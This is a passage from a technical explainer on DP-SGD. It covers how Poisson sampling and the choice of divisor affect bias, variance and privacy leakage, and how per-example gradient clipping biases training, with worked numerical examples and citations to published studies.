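# Bias and convergence in DP-SGD with Poisson sampling and per-example gradient clipping

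## What does one step of DP-SGD do?

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) trains a machine-learning model on sensitive records, such as medical files, so that the finished model reveals very little about any one record. It modifies stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a neural network. A network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters (θ), and a loss function measures how badly the network does on each training example. The gradient of the loss on one example is a vector with one entry per parameter, and points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. At each step, SGD averages the gradients of a random batch of examples and moves the parameters a little way in the direction opposite to that average.

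DP-SGD changes an ordinary SGD step in three ways. It draws the batch by Poisson sampling, shortens every per-example gradient that exceeds a set length (clipping), and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. The sampling and the noise cause random errors in the gradient estimate, which tend to cancel over many steps. Clipping can cause an error in the same direction at every step, which more steps do not cancel. DP-SGD clips gradients because of the definition of privacy it has to satisfy.

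### Privacy and sensitivity

Imagine running a randomised procedure twice, once on a dataset and once on the same dataset with one person's record taken out. If every possible result is nearly as likely in the second run as in the first, then someone who sees the result cannot tell with any confidence whether that person's record was there. That is differential privacy. The US standards agency NIST describes it as a technology for putting a number on the risk that people run when a dataset contains their information. The number comes from this inequality:

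```
P[A(D) ∈ O]  ≤  e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ
```

Here A is the procedure, D and D′ are any two neighbouring datasets (ones that differ in one record), and O is any set of possible outputs. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. In the worst case, one record can change the probability of an outcome by about 10% at ε = 0.1, by a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1, and by a factor of almost 3,000 at ε = 8. The practitioners' guide *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) describes ε below 1 as typical for simple database statistics and ε up to 10 as the looser norm in deep learning. The term δ lets the inequality fail by a small amount. It should be far below 1/N, where N is the number of records, because a procedure that satisfies the inequality could in the worst case expose each record with probability δ.

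"Differ in one record" has more than one definition. Under the add-or-remove definition, which is standard for DP-SGD with Poisson sampling, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Under the replace-one definition, one record is replaced with another, and the same ε is a guarantee roughly twice as strong. Two published values of ε are directly comparable only if they use the same definition.

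A computation can be made private by adding noise in proportion to its sensitivity, which is the largest change that one record can cause in the result, across all possible pairs of neighbouring datasets. A count of records has sensitivity 1. A sum of numbers between −1 and 1 also has sensitivity 1 under add-or-remove, but 2 under replace-one, because a −1 can become a +1. A sum of numbers with no limit on their size has infinite sensitivity, so no finite amount of noise can hide one record in it.

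Gradients of a neural network fall into this last class, because nothing limits how long the gradient on an unusual example can be. DP-SGD therefore scales any per-example gradient longer than the clipping threshold C down to length C and keeps its direction. Adding or removing one example then moves the sum by at most C. Similarly, *Duet* (2019), a programming language whose type system checks privacy proofs automatically, derives that the average of n clipped gradients has sensitivity 1/n, although the raw gradient function has unbounded sensitivity.

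DP-SGD clips each example's gradient to length at most C, then divides the sum by the expected batch size B, so one record can move the result by at most C/B. Clipping the batch average once would take less computation, and ordinary deep learning often does this for reasons unrelated to privacy, but one record could then move the result by up to 2C, however large the batch. An example with a very large gradient can dominate the average, making the clipped result a vector of length C that points along that gradient. Without the example, the result may be a vector of length C pointing the opposite way. For B = 600, the two limits differ by a factor of 1,200, so clipping only the average would require 1,200 times as much noise for the same protection.

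### The step, in order

The algorithm in its present form comes from Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. One step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch by Poisson sampling: include each of the N training examples with probability q, independently of all the others. The expected batch size is B = qN, and the realised batch size varies from step to step. With 60,000 images and q = 0.01, B is 600 and the realised size has a standard deviation of about 24.
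2. Compute the gradient g_i of the loss separately for each example i in the batch.
3. Clip each g_i to length at most C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by B.
7. Multiply by the learning rate η and subtract the result from the parameters.

As a formula:

```
θ_new = θ − (η/B) · ( Σ_{i in S} clip(g_i) + σC·z )

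clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖)
```

S is the batch, ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of g, and z is a vector of independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The divisor is the fixed number B, not the realised batch size, and this choice affects the bias of the estimate.

Step 2 accounts for most of the extra computing time. Standard software is fast because it processes a whole batch at once and returns only the summed gradient, while DP-SGD needs each example's gradient separately.

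Abadi and colleagues add noise at every training step, rather than only to the final parameters, because nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can shift the outcome of a whole training run, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. Later computation that does not look at the data again cannot weaken differential privacy, so steps 6 and 7 add no privacy loss. The privacy loss of the whole run is then found by adding up the losses from all the training steps.

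The privacy guarantee depends on σ, q, the number of steps and δ, but not on C, because the noise is proportional to C. Halving C therefore halves the noise without weakening privacy, which makes a small threshold attractive.

### Three gradients by hand

Suppose a dataset has three examples and a model has two parameters. The sampling rate q is 1, so every batch contains all three examples and the batch size B is 3, and the clipping norm C is 1. We leave out the noise to make the arithmetic easier to follow, although this removes the privacy guarantee.

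| Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |

Clipping scales the first gradient to a fifth of its length, leaves the second unchanged because it is already within the clipping threshold, and halves the third. The clipped gradients sum to (1.2, −0.2), and dividing by 3 gives (0.4, −0.067). With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters change by (−0.04, +0.007).

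Without clipping, the sum is (3.6, 2), the average is (1.2, 0.667), and the parameters change by (−0.12, −0.067). Clipping shortens the step and also changes its direction, so the second parameter moves up instead of down.

In the same example, clipping only the average gives less protection. The unclipped average has length 1.37, so clipping it to length 1 gives (0.874, 0.486). Removing the first example, whose gradient is (3, 4), while keeping the divisor at 3 changes the average to (0.2, −0.667), which is already shorter than 1 and isn't clipped. The output therefore moves by 1.34. With per-example clipping, removing the first example subtracts (0.6, 0.8)/3 from the result, which moves it by 0.33, exactly the limit C/B. The movement would still be only 0.33 if that example's gradient were a thousand times longer.

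### Why sampling helps privacy

A step's output can reveal nothing about a person whose record the step did not draw. An observer who does not know which examples were drawn therefore learns less about everyone, an effect called privacy amplification by subsampling. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2018) gives the exact amplification for Poisson sampling. If a procedure satisfies (ε, δ) on the batch, then with sampling rate q it satisfies (ε′, qδ) on the full dataset, where e^ε′ = 1 + q(e^ε − 1). For ε = 1 and q = 0.01, ε′ is about 0.017.

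Privacy losses accumulate over the thousands of steps that training needs, so a reduction of this size determines whether the method is usable. Using a tighter accounting method called the "moments accountant", Abadi and colleagues calculated that 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001 have a total ε of about 1.26. The best general-purpose theorem for adding up losses gave 9.34 for the same sampled steps. The moments accountant uses the fact that the noise is Gaussian.

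These figures hold for Poisson sampling, but most software shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size, because variable batches are awkward for the hardware. Abadi and colleagues noted that efficient practice shuffles while the analysis assumes independent draws. *Bridging the Privacy Accounting Gap in DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2025) showed that at small σ, shuffled training has a much larger true ε than the Poisson formula gives. One remedy is to make Poisson sampling practical. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) does this by fixing a maximum batch size well above B, filling smaller batches with dummy examples of zero weight, and dropping the excess examples in the rare batch that is too big.

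### Bias, variance and two targets

The vector from step 6 is an estimator, a random quantity used to approximate a fixed target. Its bias is its average over all the random draws minus the target. Its variance is its expected squared distance from that average. Its expected squared error is the variance plus the squared length of the bias.

For DP-SGD there are two candidate targets, and a good deal of confusion comes from switching between them.

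- The true average gradient is the mean of all N per-example gradients, (1/N) Σ g_i. Gradient descent on the training loss would follow it.
- The clipped average is the mean of the same N gradients after clipping, (1/N) Σ clip(g_i).

The clipping bias is the clipped average minus the true average. In the three-gradient example, it is (0.4, −0.067) − (1.2, 0.667) = (−0.8, −0.733). Clipping is not random, so it adds no variance and the entire error is bias.

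The DP-SGD estimate has no bias relative to the average of the clipped gradients. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024) prove this in *Subsampling is not Magic* for an estimate of the sum of the clipped gradients, and dividing by N extends the result to the average. They also split the variance into a part from the random batch and a part from the added noise. The noise contributes (σC/B)² to the variance of each coordinate of the estimated average.

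The noise added in a single step can be larger than the averaged gradient. In one of their experiments on handwritten digits, Abadi and colleagues used σ = 4, C = 4 for each layer of the network, and B = 600, which gives noise with a standard deviation of 16/600, or about 0.027, per coordinate. The first layer had 60 inputs and 1,000 units, hence 60,000 weights, and the noise vector over those weights has a length of about 6.5. The average of the clipped gradients has a length of about 4 at most. The network still reached 95% test accuracy at ε = 2 because noise with mean zero largely cancels over many steps, whereas a bias would not.

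### Where the method came from

The first versions did not clip gradients, so the two targets were the same. Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate (2013), in *Stochastic gradient descent with differentially private updates*, added noise to SGD for linear classification, where the form of the loss limits the length of each gradient. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, treated convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, with no false minima) and assumed that each example's loss is Lipschitz, meaning that it cannot change faster than a known rate L. L therefore bounds the length of each gradient, as C does in DP-SGD. At each of about N² steps, their algorithm picks one random example and adds noise to its gradient. Amplification by sampling reduces the privacy loss per step enough to allow this many steps. The noisy gradient is an unbiased estimate of the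 true gradient, and their proof that the algorithm comes close to the optimum depends on this.

Deep networks have no such known rate. Abadi and colleagues wanted to train networks with up to millions of parameters, so they replaced the assumption with clipping, which can make the average clipped gradient differ from the true average gradient. They describe the average over a random batch as an unbiased estimator, as in ordinary SGD, and write a few pages later that clipping "destroys the unbiasedness of the gradient estimate". Both statements are right if the first is about estimating the average clipped gradient and the second is about estimating the true average gradient.

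## Does Poisson sampling bias the gradient estimate?

Poisson sampling does not bias the estimate of the average clipped gradient, provided that the program divides the sum by the fixed number B. Many programs instead divide by the number of examples drawn, or discard examples when a batch is too big for memory. Both practices can make the estimate slightly too short on average, but they do not change its average direction. Clipping can change both the length and the direction, and no choice of sampling method or divisor corrects the change in direction.

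### Dividing by the fixed size B

Give each example i a variable b_i that equals 1 if the example is in the batch and 0 if it is not. Under Poisson sampling b_i is 1 with probability q, so its average value is q. The estimate from one step is then a sum over all N examples:

```
estimate = (1/B) · Σ_i b_i · clip(g_i)  +  (σC/B) · z
```

At given parameters the clipped gradients are fixed vectors, and only b_i and z are random. The noise z averages to zero. Replacing each b_i by its average q, and using B = qN, gives

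```
E[estimate] = (1/(qN)) · Σ_i q · clip(g_i) = (1/N) · Σ_i clip(g_i)
```

which is the clipped average. The proof follows Räisä and colleagues and holds for any model, any loss, any clipping threshold and any batch size. It concerns a single step at given parameters, and does not imply that the parameters at the end of training are right on average.

The proof requires only that every example has the same chance q of entering the batch, not that the draws are independent, so a scheme that draws exactly B examples at random has the same mean. Birrell, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent with Fixed-Size Minibatches*, note that the mean is the same for Poisson batches and for fixed-size batches drawn with or without replacement. Independence matters for the variance and the privacy analysis.

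We can check this by listing every possible batch of the three clipped gradients from the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, 0) and (0, −1). The gradients' average is (0.4, −0.067). With q = 1/2, B is 1.5 and each of the eight batches has probability 1/8.

| Examples in the batch | Sum | Sum ÷ 1.5 | Sum ÷ realised size |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | counted as (0, 0) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.533) | (0.6, 0.8) |
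| 2 | (0.6, 0) | (0.4, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
| 3 | (0, −1) | (0, −0.667) | (0, −1) |
| 1, 2 | (1.2, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.533) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| 1, 3 | (0.6, −0.2) | (0.4, −0.133) | (0.3, −0.1) |
| 2, 3 | (0.6, −1) | (0.4, −0.667) | (0.3, −0.5) |
| 1, 2, 3 | (1.2, −0.2) | (0.8, −0.133) | (0.4, −0.067) |
| Average of the eight | (0.6, −0.1) | (0.4, −0.067) | (0.35, −0.058) |

Division by 1.5 reproduces the clipped average exactly, although no single batch does.

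### Dividing by the realised size

The last column of the table is too short by one eighth, entirely because of the empty batch. Every batch of k examples has the same probability, q^k(1−q)^(N−k). Given its size, the batch is therefore a uniformly random subset, and its average is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole dataset. The noise still averages to zero, whatever its scale. So dividing by the realised size gives an unbiased estimate of the clipped average as long as the batch contains at least one example.

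An empty batch has no gradients to average. If the program uses zero as the estimate, the mean of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − (1−q)^N. For small q, the probability of an empty batch is close to e^−B. At B = 4 that is about 1.8%, which on average has the same effect as lowering the learning rate by 1.8%. At B = 500 it is around 10^−218, so empty batches won't occur in practice.

With the fixed divisor, empty batches need no special treatment. The zero from an empty batch should be included in the average because larger batches make up for it. For example, a batch of three, divided by 1.5, contributes twice its mean gradient. *Statistical Inference for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Xia, Zhang and Cai, 2025) adopts this convention for Poisson sampling.

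### Capping the batch

When Birrell and colleagues trained a small image classifier with an average batch of 120, memory use ranged from about 8 to 23 gigabytes under Poisson sampling, compared with a constant 15 for fixed-size batches. Setting a maximum batch size M and padding smaller batches keeps memory use constant. If a batch exceeds M, the program could remove the excess examples at random.

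Padding adds zeros to the sum and changes nothing. Removal makes the sum too small. If the draw produces K examples and the program keeps min(K, M) of them at random, the survivors are still a uniformly random subset, and their clipped gradients add up on average to min(K, M) times the clipped average. After division by B, the mean of the estimate is

```
E[estimate] = (E[min(K, M)] / B) · clipped average
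```

In the example with three gradients, a batch-size cap of 2 affects only the batch that contains all three. E[min(K, 2)] is 1.375, so the cap scales the mean by 1.375/1.5 = 0.917, from (0.4, −0.067) to (0.367, −0.061), without changing its direction.

For a dataset of 50,000 examples with B = 500, a cap of exactly 500 would drop about 9 examples per step on average and shrink the estimate by 1.8%. A cap of 567, three standard deviations above the mean, would shrink it by about 0.002%. Caps used in practice are looser still. Chua and colleagues used 1,328 for an expected size of 1,024 and 266,475 for 262,144, which are between eight and ten standard deviations above the mean. These caps leave about 23% of the memory slots idle at the small size and under 2% at the large one.

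Capping the batch size preserves the direction of the expected gradient only because it removes examples at random. A program that always dropped the last examples in file order would under-represent them whenever a batch exceeded the cap, which would bias the estimate away from their gradients.

### How much variance the random size adds

With the fixed divisor, the estimate before noise equals K/B times the average over the batch, so a batch 5% larger than expected gives a step 5% longer. This variation in batch size makes the Poisson estimate more variable than one from a batch of fixed size.

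Each b_i has variance q(1−q), and the draws are independent, so the variance of the Poisson estimate, summed over all coordinates, is

```
(1/B²) · Σ_i q(1−q) · ‖clip(g_i)‖²  =  ((1−q)/B) · mean of ‖clip(g_i)‖²
```

The mean of the squared lengths splits into the squared length of the clipped average plus the mean squared distance of the clipped gradients from that average. A fixed-size batch has the distance part too, apart from a factor of N/(N−1). What Poisson sampling adds is the other part:

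```
extra variance ≈ ((1−q)/B) · ‖clipped average‖²
```

Since (1−q)/B is the variance of K/B, the extra term comes entirely from the varying length. Birrell and colleagues derive the same gap for each direction separately. They note that the gap matters most far from an optimum, where the average gradient is large, and vanishes where the average gradient is zero.

With N = 50,000 and B = 500, q is 0.01, and the batch size has a standard deviation of √495, or about 22 examples (4.4% of B). This variation in batch size adds variance of about 0.002 times the squared length of the clipped average. The privacy noise usually adds far more. It contributes dσ²C²/B² to the squared error, where d is the number of parameters. The random batch size contributes at most C²/B, because the clipped average cannot be longer than C. With a million parameters and σ = 1, the noise contributes at least 2,000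 times as much squared error as the random batch size.

Xia and colleagues show how sampling variance fades over a whole run. They study the average of all the parameter values visited during training, on a strongly convex loss (one with a single, well-curved minimum) and with gradients of bounded sensitivity, which need no clipping. The error of this average has three independent parts, which come from the finite dataset, the random batches, and the privacy noise. The batch part equals the dataset part divided by the number of passes through the data, so random batches add as much variance as the finite dataset after one pass and a tenth as much after ten. Xia and colleagues also remark that fixed-size batches can be more statistically efficient than Poisson batches.

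Larger batches reduce the sampling variance, but they also weaken privacy amplification, so σ has to rise to keep ε the same. Räisä and colleagues prove that the required σ becomes proportional to q as the number of steps grows. In this limit, the noise in the averaged gradient, σC/B, is the same at every batch size, so larger batches reduce the sampling variance without adding noise.

Fixed-size batches remove the extra term but weaken the privacy guarantee under the add-or-remove definition. If one record is removed from the dataset, another must replace it in any fixed-size batch that contained it, so the sum can change by 2C instead of C. Birrell and colleagues find that this roughly doubles ε at the same σ. Under the replace-one definition, the sum can change by 2C with either scheme, and the two schemes' guarantees agree to leading order in q.

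### Does the random size hurt training?

Chua and colleagues tested this on an advertising dataset from Criteo with about 46 million examples, each describing an ad by 13 numbers and 26 categories. They trained a network of about 78 million parameters to predict whether a user would click, and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above an unclicked one. In one set of runs they fixed ε at 5, varied the expected batch size from 1,024 to 262,144, and trained for one pass or five. In another they fixed the batch size at 65,536 and varied ε from 1 to 256. At the same σ, capped Poisson batches and shuffled batches of fixed size gave similar AUC in all of these runs.

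Without clipping and noise, Poisson batches did worse than shuffled ones. Chua and colleagues suggest that this is because independent draws leave some examples out of training. About e^−E of the examples never enter a batch in E epochs' worth of steps, which is 37% for one epoch and 0.7% for five, whereas shuffling uses every example once per epoch. Poisson sampling showed no such disadvantage in private training, and it did better than shuffling at small ε once Chua and colleagues gave the shuffled runs the larger noise that their true privacy loss requires.

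The ad-click results come from a single dataset, but results on image and text data agree with them. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) trained with both kinds of batch at equal σ and divided the Poisson sums by the expected batch size. The table gives their test accuracies after 25 passes over the data for a standard image network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and for a 136-million-parameter language model that sorts AG News stories by topic.

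| Task | Batch size | σ | Shuffled | Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.29 | 43.4% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 0.33 | 61.9% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 0.45 | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| AG News | 128 | 0.27 | 82.6% | 82.7% |
| AG News | 512 | 0.30 | 82.7% | 82.3% |

Across one, 10 and 25 passes, Poisson batches were ahead in all nine CIFAR-10 comparisons, by 0.1 to 2.6 points, and in two of the six on AG News. The noise here is too weak for serious privacy (at batch size 128 on CIFAR-10, ε is at least 219 after 25 passes), so any harm from the varying batch size should be easier to see.

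Birrell and colleagues report the opposite ordering. They trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, after non-private pretraining on the related CIFAR-100, with B = 120, C = 3, σ = 6 and 250 passes. Over five random seeds, fixed-size batches reached 63.87% on average and Poisson batches 61.57%. The fixed-size runs also had a somewhat higher ε, so the two methods were not compared at equal privacy. Birrell and colleagues conjecture that fixed-size batches did better because their gradients have lower variance. This is doubtful, because the network's convolutional layers have roughly 545,000 weights, and at σ = 6 the privacy noise adds more than 100,000 times as much squared error as the random batch size can. The random batch size makes the length of each step fluctuate by about 9%, but this should largely cancel over some 100,000 steps. Something else in the two set-ups may be responsible.

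### Can the divisor reveal who is in the data?

Dividing by the realised batch size is almost unbiased and removes the fluctuation in length, but Räisä and colleagues reject it because the realised size "might leak private information". It can do so in two ways.

Adding one example can change the averaged gradient by more than C/B, the limit that the privacy analysis assumes. Suppose a batch holds 500 examples whose clipped gradients all have length C and point the same way, so their average also has length C. Adding an example with the opposite gradient reduces the average to 499/501 of C, a change of 2C/501, which is nearly twice the limit.

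After division, the noise has standard deviation σC/K, so it also depends on the batch size. An observer who knows the other people's gradients, as the definition of differential privacy allows, can subtract them to isolate the noise. A model with a million parameters has a million noise values, enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 0.07%. Going from 500 examples to 501 changes that standard deviation by 0.2%. Random sampling gives some protection because the observer does not know how many others were in the batch, but the noise still reveals the batch size, which the usual amplification analysis assumes is hidden.

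Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, extend this objection to the divisor qN. The standard analysis covers the noisy sum before division. But under the add-or-remove definition, neighbouring datasets have N and N + 1 records, so a program that computes its divisor from the record count divides by qN for one and q(N + 1) for the other. The noise then has a different scale for each dataset, and an observer can measure that scale more precisely when the model has more parameters. Wang and colleagues prove that at q = 1 this difference leaks information, and that the privacy guarantee collapses as the number of parameters grows. For q below 1, their bound assumes an observer who also knows which examples were drawn. A bound weaker than the claimed guarantee therefore shows only that a violation is possible.

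They then audited four published training methods, three of them built on Opacus, Meta's open-source library for DP-SGD. For each method, they ran one training step 10,000 times on datasets of four and five examples taken from CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images, with σ = 10 and C = 0.1, and tested how well an observer could tell the two datasets apart. All four leaked more than the standard analysis allows. This is expected with a divisor of qN, because going from four records to five cuts the standard deviation of the noise by 20%, and an observer can estimate that standard deviation to within about 0.4% even from the smaller models, which have 26,010 parameters.

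Wang and colleagues chose tiny datasets because their audit takes too much computation on large ones. With 60,000 records and 1.5 million parameters, one record changes the noise scale by 0.0017%, and an observer can measure that scale from a single step only to within 0.06%. After 10,000 steps the measurement is a hundred times more precise, so the difference is almost three standard errors. A divisor that actually changes with the record count is therefore a flaw at realistic dataset sizes too, if the observer sees every step.

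Wang and colleagues found that the divisor in Opacus has changed between versions. An early version, 0.13.0, divided by the realised batch size, later ones by qN, and recent ones by qN rounded down to a whole number, although the paper gives conflicting accounts of which 1.x release introduced the rounding. They also cite an audit by Cebere and colleagues, which found that on small datasets Opacus reported an ε of about 1.2 when the measured leakage corresponded to about 2.5. The audit found no such gap on large datasets.

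Dividing the noisy sum by a public constant B does not change the privacy guarantee, because anyone who sees the averaged gradient can multiply it by B to recover the sum. Räisä and colleagues prove that such a reversible transformation leaves ε and δ unchanged. This argument holds whenever the divisor is the same for both neighbouring datasets. That includes a B fixed before training, and qN under the replace-one definition, where both datasets have N records. It does not include the realised batch size, or a qN that the program recomputes from the true record count under add-or-remove.

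Wang and colleagues show that the standard guarantee holds with the rounded divisor if rounding gives the same whole number for both datasets. But this condition often fails, because people tend to choose q so that qN is a whole number, and removing one example then lowers the divisor. With q = 0.01 and rounding down, datasets of 50,000 and 50,001 both give 500, but one of 49,999 gives 499.

The remedy is to choose B and q once and keep them fixed. If the true count is 49,999 while B stays at 500, the mean of the estimate is 0.99998 times the clipped average. This very small error changes only the length of the mean, and it is worth accepting for a divisor that reveals nothing about the data.

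### Truncated batches and visible counts

A cap creates a privacy problem even with a constant divisor. When a batch is full, removing one person's record lets in another example that the cap had excluded, so the sum can change by 2C, as with fixed-size batches. Chua and colleagues set the cap so high that the chance of ever reaching it was negligible, and added that chance, suitably scaled, to δ. *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling* (Ganesh, 2025) counts the doubled sensitivity only in proportion to the probability that the cap takes effect, which allows a lower cap and leaves less memory idle. This analysis requires excess examples to be dropped at random, which is also necessary for the gradient's direction to be unbiased. Under add-or-remove adjacency, its guarantee depends on the size of the dataset, and Ganesh advises against using that version when the same data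 are also used in other private computations.

The batch size can be visible whichever divisor is used. For example, when many phones or hospitals each send in a clipped gradient, the server that adds them up can count the messages. *Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) hides the true count by adding a random number of dummy contributions, each a zero vector, before anyone sees the total. This also deals with the cap on batch size, because for a given visible count a dummy, rather than another person, takes a missing person's place, so the sum changes by at most C. In their calculations, the extra privacy loss was below 1% once the average number of dummies equalled the standard deviation of the batch size, which is about 22 dummies per step for B = 500 in a dataset of 50,000. Zeros do not change the sum, so the estimate stays unbiased with a fixed divisor. If there is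 also a cap, dummies can push real examples out of a full batch and shrink the estimate slightly, unless the cap is raised to make room for them.

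## Why does clipping each example bias the gradient?

DP-SGD gives an unbiased estimate of the average of the clipped per-example gradients, but this average differs from the true average gradient unless the parts that clipping removes sum to zero.

### What clipping removes

From a gradient g_i longer than C, clipping removes the fraction 1 − C/‖g_i‖. The clipping bias is therefore minus the average of the removed parts:

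```
clipped average − true average  =  −(1/N) · Σ_{i: ‖g_i‖ > C} (1 − C/‖g_i‖) · g_i
```

In the three-gradient example, where C = 1, clipping removes (2.4, 3.2) from the first gradient, nothing from the second and (0, −1) from the third. The removed parts add up to (2.4, 2.2). Dividing by 3 and reversing the sign gives the clipping bias found earlier, (−0.8, −0.733).

The clipping bias depends on the N per-example gradients and the clipping threshold C, but not on the sampling rate q or the expected batch size B, so it is the same whether B is 1 or N.

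Clipping removes a part of length ‖g_i‖ − C from g_i, so the bias cannot be longer than the average of these lengths. In the example that average is 1.67, but the bias has length 1.09 because the removed parts point in different directions and partly cancel. Xu, Ranbaduge and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Clipping*, prove a looser bound, the mean squared gradient length divided by C, which is 9.8 here. Both bounds can far exceed the actual bias. If the removed parts cancel completely, there is no bias even when clipping shortens every gradient, so the share of examples above the threshold is a poor guide to the size of the bias.

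### Length and direction

The clipped average is a weighted average in which example i has weight min(1, C/‖g_i‖). In the example, the weights are 0.2, 1 and 0.5. If the weights were equal, clipping would only shorten the average, but unequal weights also turn it away from the long gradients and towards the short ones. The true average has length 1.37 and points 29° above the horizontal axis, while the clipped average has length 0.41 and points 9.5° below the axis.

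A learning rate 3.4 times as large would make up for the lost length, giving (1.35, −0.23) instead of (1.2, 0.667), but no learning rate can correct the direction. Clipping can also lengthen the average, because the true average is zero at the optimum and any bias there makes the clipped average nonzero.

The full gradient is the average over the whole dataset. Clipping it, unlike clipping each example, preserves its direction because it multiplies one vector by one positive factor. The result is zero only where the full gradient is zero, and in the example it still points 29° above the axis. Ordinary deep learning comes close to this when it clips the average gradient of a large batch. With small batches some bias returns, because a batch with an unusually long average gradient gets less weight than the others. With batches of one, the method is the same as per-example clipping.

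Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, tested whether clipping does more harm by changing the gradient's length or its direction. They trained networks without noise on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, after removing most of the 8s. One network took steps in the unclipped direction with the clipped length, and the other used the clipped direction with the unclipped length.

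| Error in each step | Accuracy on 2s | Accuracy on 8s | Loss on 2s | Loss on 8s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 99.0% | 93.5% | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% | 0.076 | 0.518 |

The error in direction did more damage to both digits, and much more to the rare one. Esipova and colleagues explain that under-represented or complex groups tend to have long gradients, so clipping repeatedly reduces their weight. Xu and colleagues still described this misalignment as "a critical challenge" in October 2026.

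### Three numbers on a line

*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) gives a small example in which clipped training converges to the wrong value. The model has one parameter x, and each example i is a number a_i with loss ½(x − a_i)² and gradient x − a_i. If the three numbers are −3, −3 and 9, the average gradient is x − 1, so the optimum is their mean, x = 1.

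At x = 1 the three gradients are 4, 4 and −8, which sum to zero. Clipping with C = 1 turns them into 1, 1 and −1, whose average is 1/3. Training subtracts this from x, so x moves down, away from the optimum.

To find where it stops, suppose that x is close enough to −3 for clipping to leave the gradients of the two examples there alone. Each of those is x + 3. The gradient of the example at 9 is longer than C, so clipping makes it −C. The sum is zero when

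```
2(x + 3) − C = 0,   so   x = C/2 − 3
```

At this point the two equal gradients have length C/2, which is below C as assumed. The third has length 12 − C/2, which is at least C when C ≤ 8, so the formula holds for those thresholds. For C above 8, the fixed point is the true optimum.

| C | Fixed point | Average loss there | Average clipped gradient at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 16 | 0 |
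| 4 | −1 | 18 | 1.33 |
| 2 | −2 | 20.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 22.1 | 0.33 |
| towards 0 | −3 | 24 | towards 0 |

As C approaches 0, every example's clipped gradient has the same length, so only its direction matters. The clipped average is then zero when x is the median, with as many examples above it as below. Two of the three numbers are −3, so the median is −3.

The last column gives the clipping bias at the optimum, which does not predict how far the fixed point is from the optimum. Lowering C from 4 to 1 cuts the bias to a quarter but moves the fixed point 1.5 further away. A smaller threshold weakens the push that moves x off the optimum, but it weakens the pull back just as much.

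### Smaller steps and longer training

The fixed point depends on the data and on C, but not on the learning rate η. The learning rate scales the whole clipped average, so it does not change where that average is zero. If C = 1 and x starts at the optimum, x falls by η/3 per step until it reaches −2, then slows as it approaches −2.5. Ignoring random errors, x takes 90 steps to reach −2 if η = 0.1 and 900 if η = 0.01.

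Random batches and privacy noise make x fluctuate around its path. Smaller steps reduce these fluctuations, which is why ordinary SGD lowers the learning rate during training. In DP-SGD, lowering the learning rate brings x closer to −2.5, not to 1. Taking more steps has the same effect and also increases the privacy loss.

### A flat stretch

Clipping can also make the average gradient zero away from the optimum, so that it no longer moves the parameters towards the optimum. Chen and colleagues give an example with two numbers, −3 and 3, whose mean is 0, and C = 1. At every x from −2 to 2, the gradients x + 3 and x − 3 have opposite signs and length at least 1, so clipping makes them 1 and −1, and they cancel. Every point in that range, including the optimum at 0, is therefore a fixed point.

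At x = 2 the unclipped gradients are 5 and −1, with an average of 2, so plain gradient descent would move x towards 0. Clipped training leaves x at 2, where the loss is 6.5, compared with 4.5 at 0. With noise, x drifts at random within the range, and nothing pulls it towards the middle.

Chen and colleagues ran DP-SGD, with its noise, on both of these problems and on a larger one with 10,000 points in ten dimensions, drawn from three clusters with different centres. In each case, DP-SGD settled away from the optimum.

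### Clipping as a change of loss

For squared distance, both examples have a common explanation. Let r be the distance between x and a_i. The loss ½r² has a gradient of length r, which clipping limits to C. The clipped gradient is exactly the gradient of another loss:

```
H(r) = r²/2           if r ≤ C
H(r) = C·r − C²/2     if r > C
```

Clipping the gradient of half the squared distance at C gives the gradient of Huber's loss, which comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few extreme data points cannot spoil. The loss is quadratic up to distance C and linear beyond it, so a distant point affects the gradient no more than one at distance C. DP-SGD on squared distances therefore minimises the average Huber loss. The minimum is the mean when C is large and moves to the median as C shrinks. For the numbers −3 and 3 with C = 1, the average Huber loss equals 2.5 at every x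 from −2 to 2, so the average clipped gradient is zero there and does not move x toward the mean, 0.

The algorithm treats the 9 in the first example the same way whether it is a typing error or comes from a rare but real patient. If it is an error, −2.5 is arguably a better summary of the data than 1, but if it is real, clipped training has mostly ignored that patient.

### Generalised linear models

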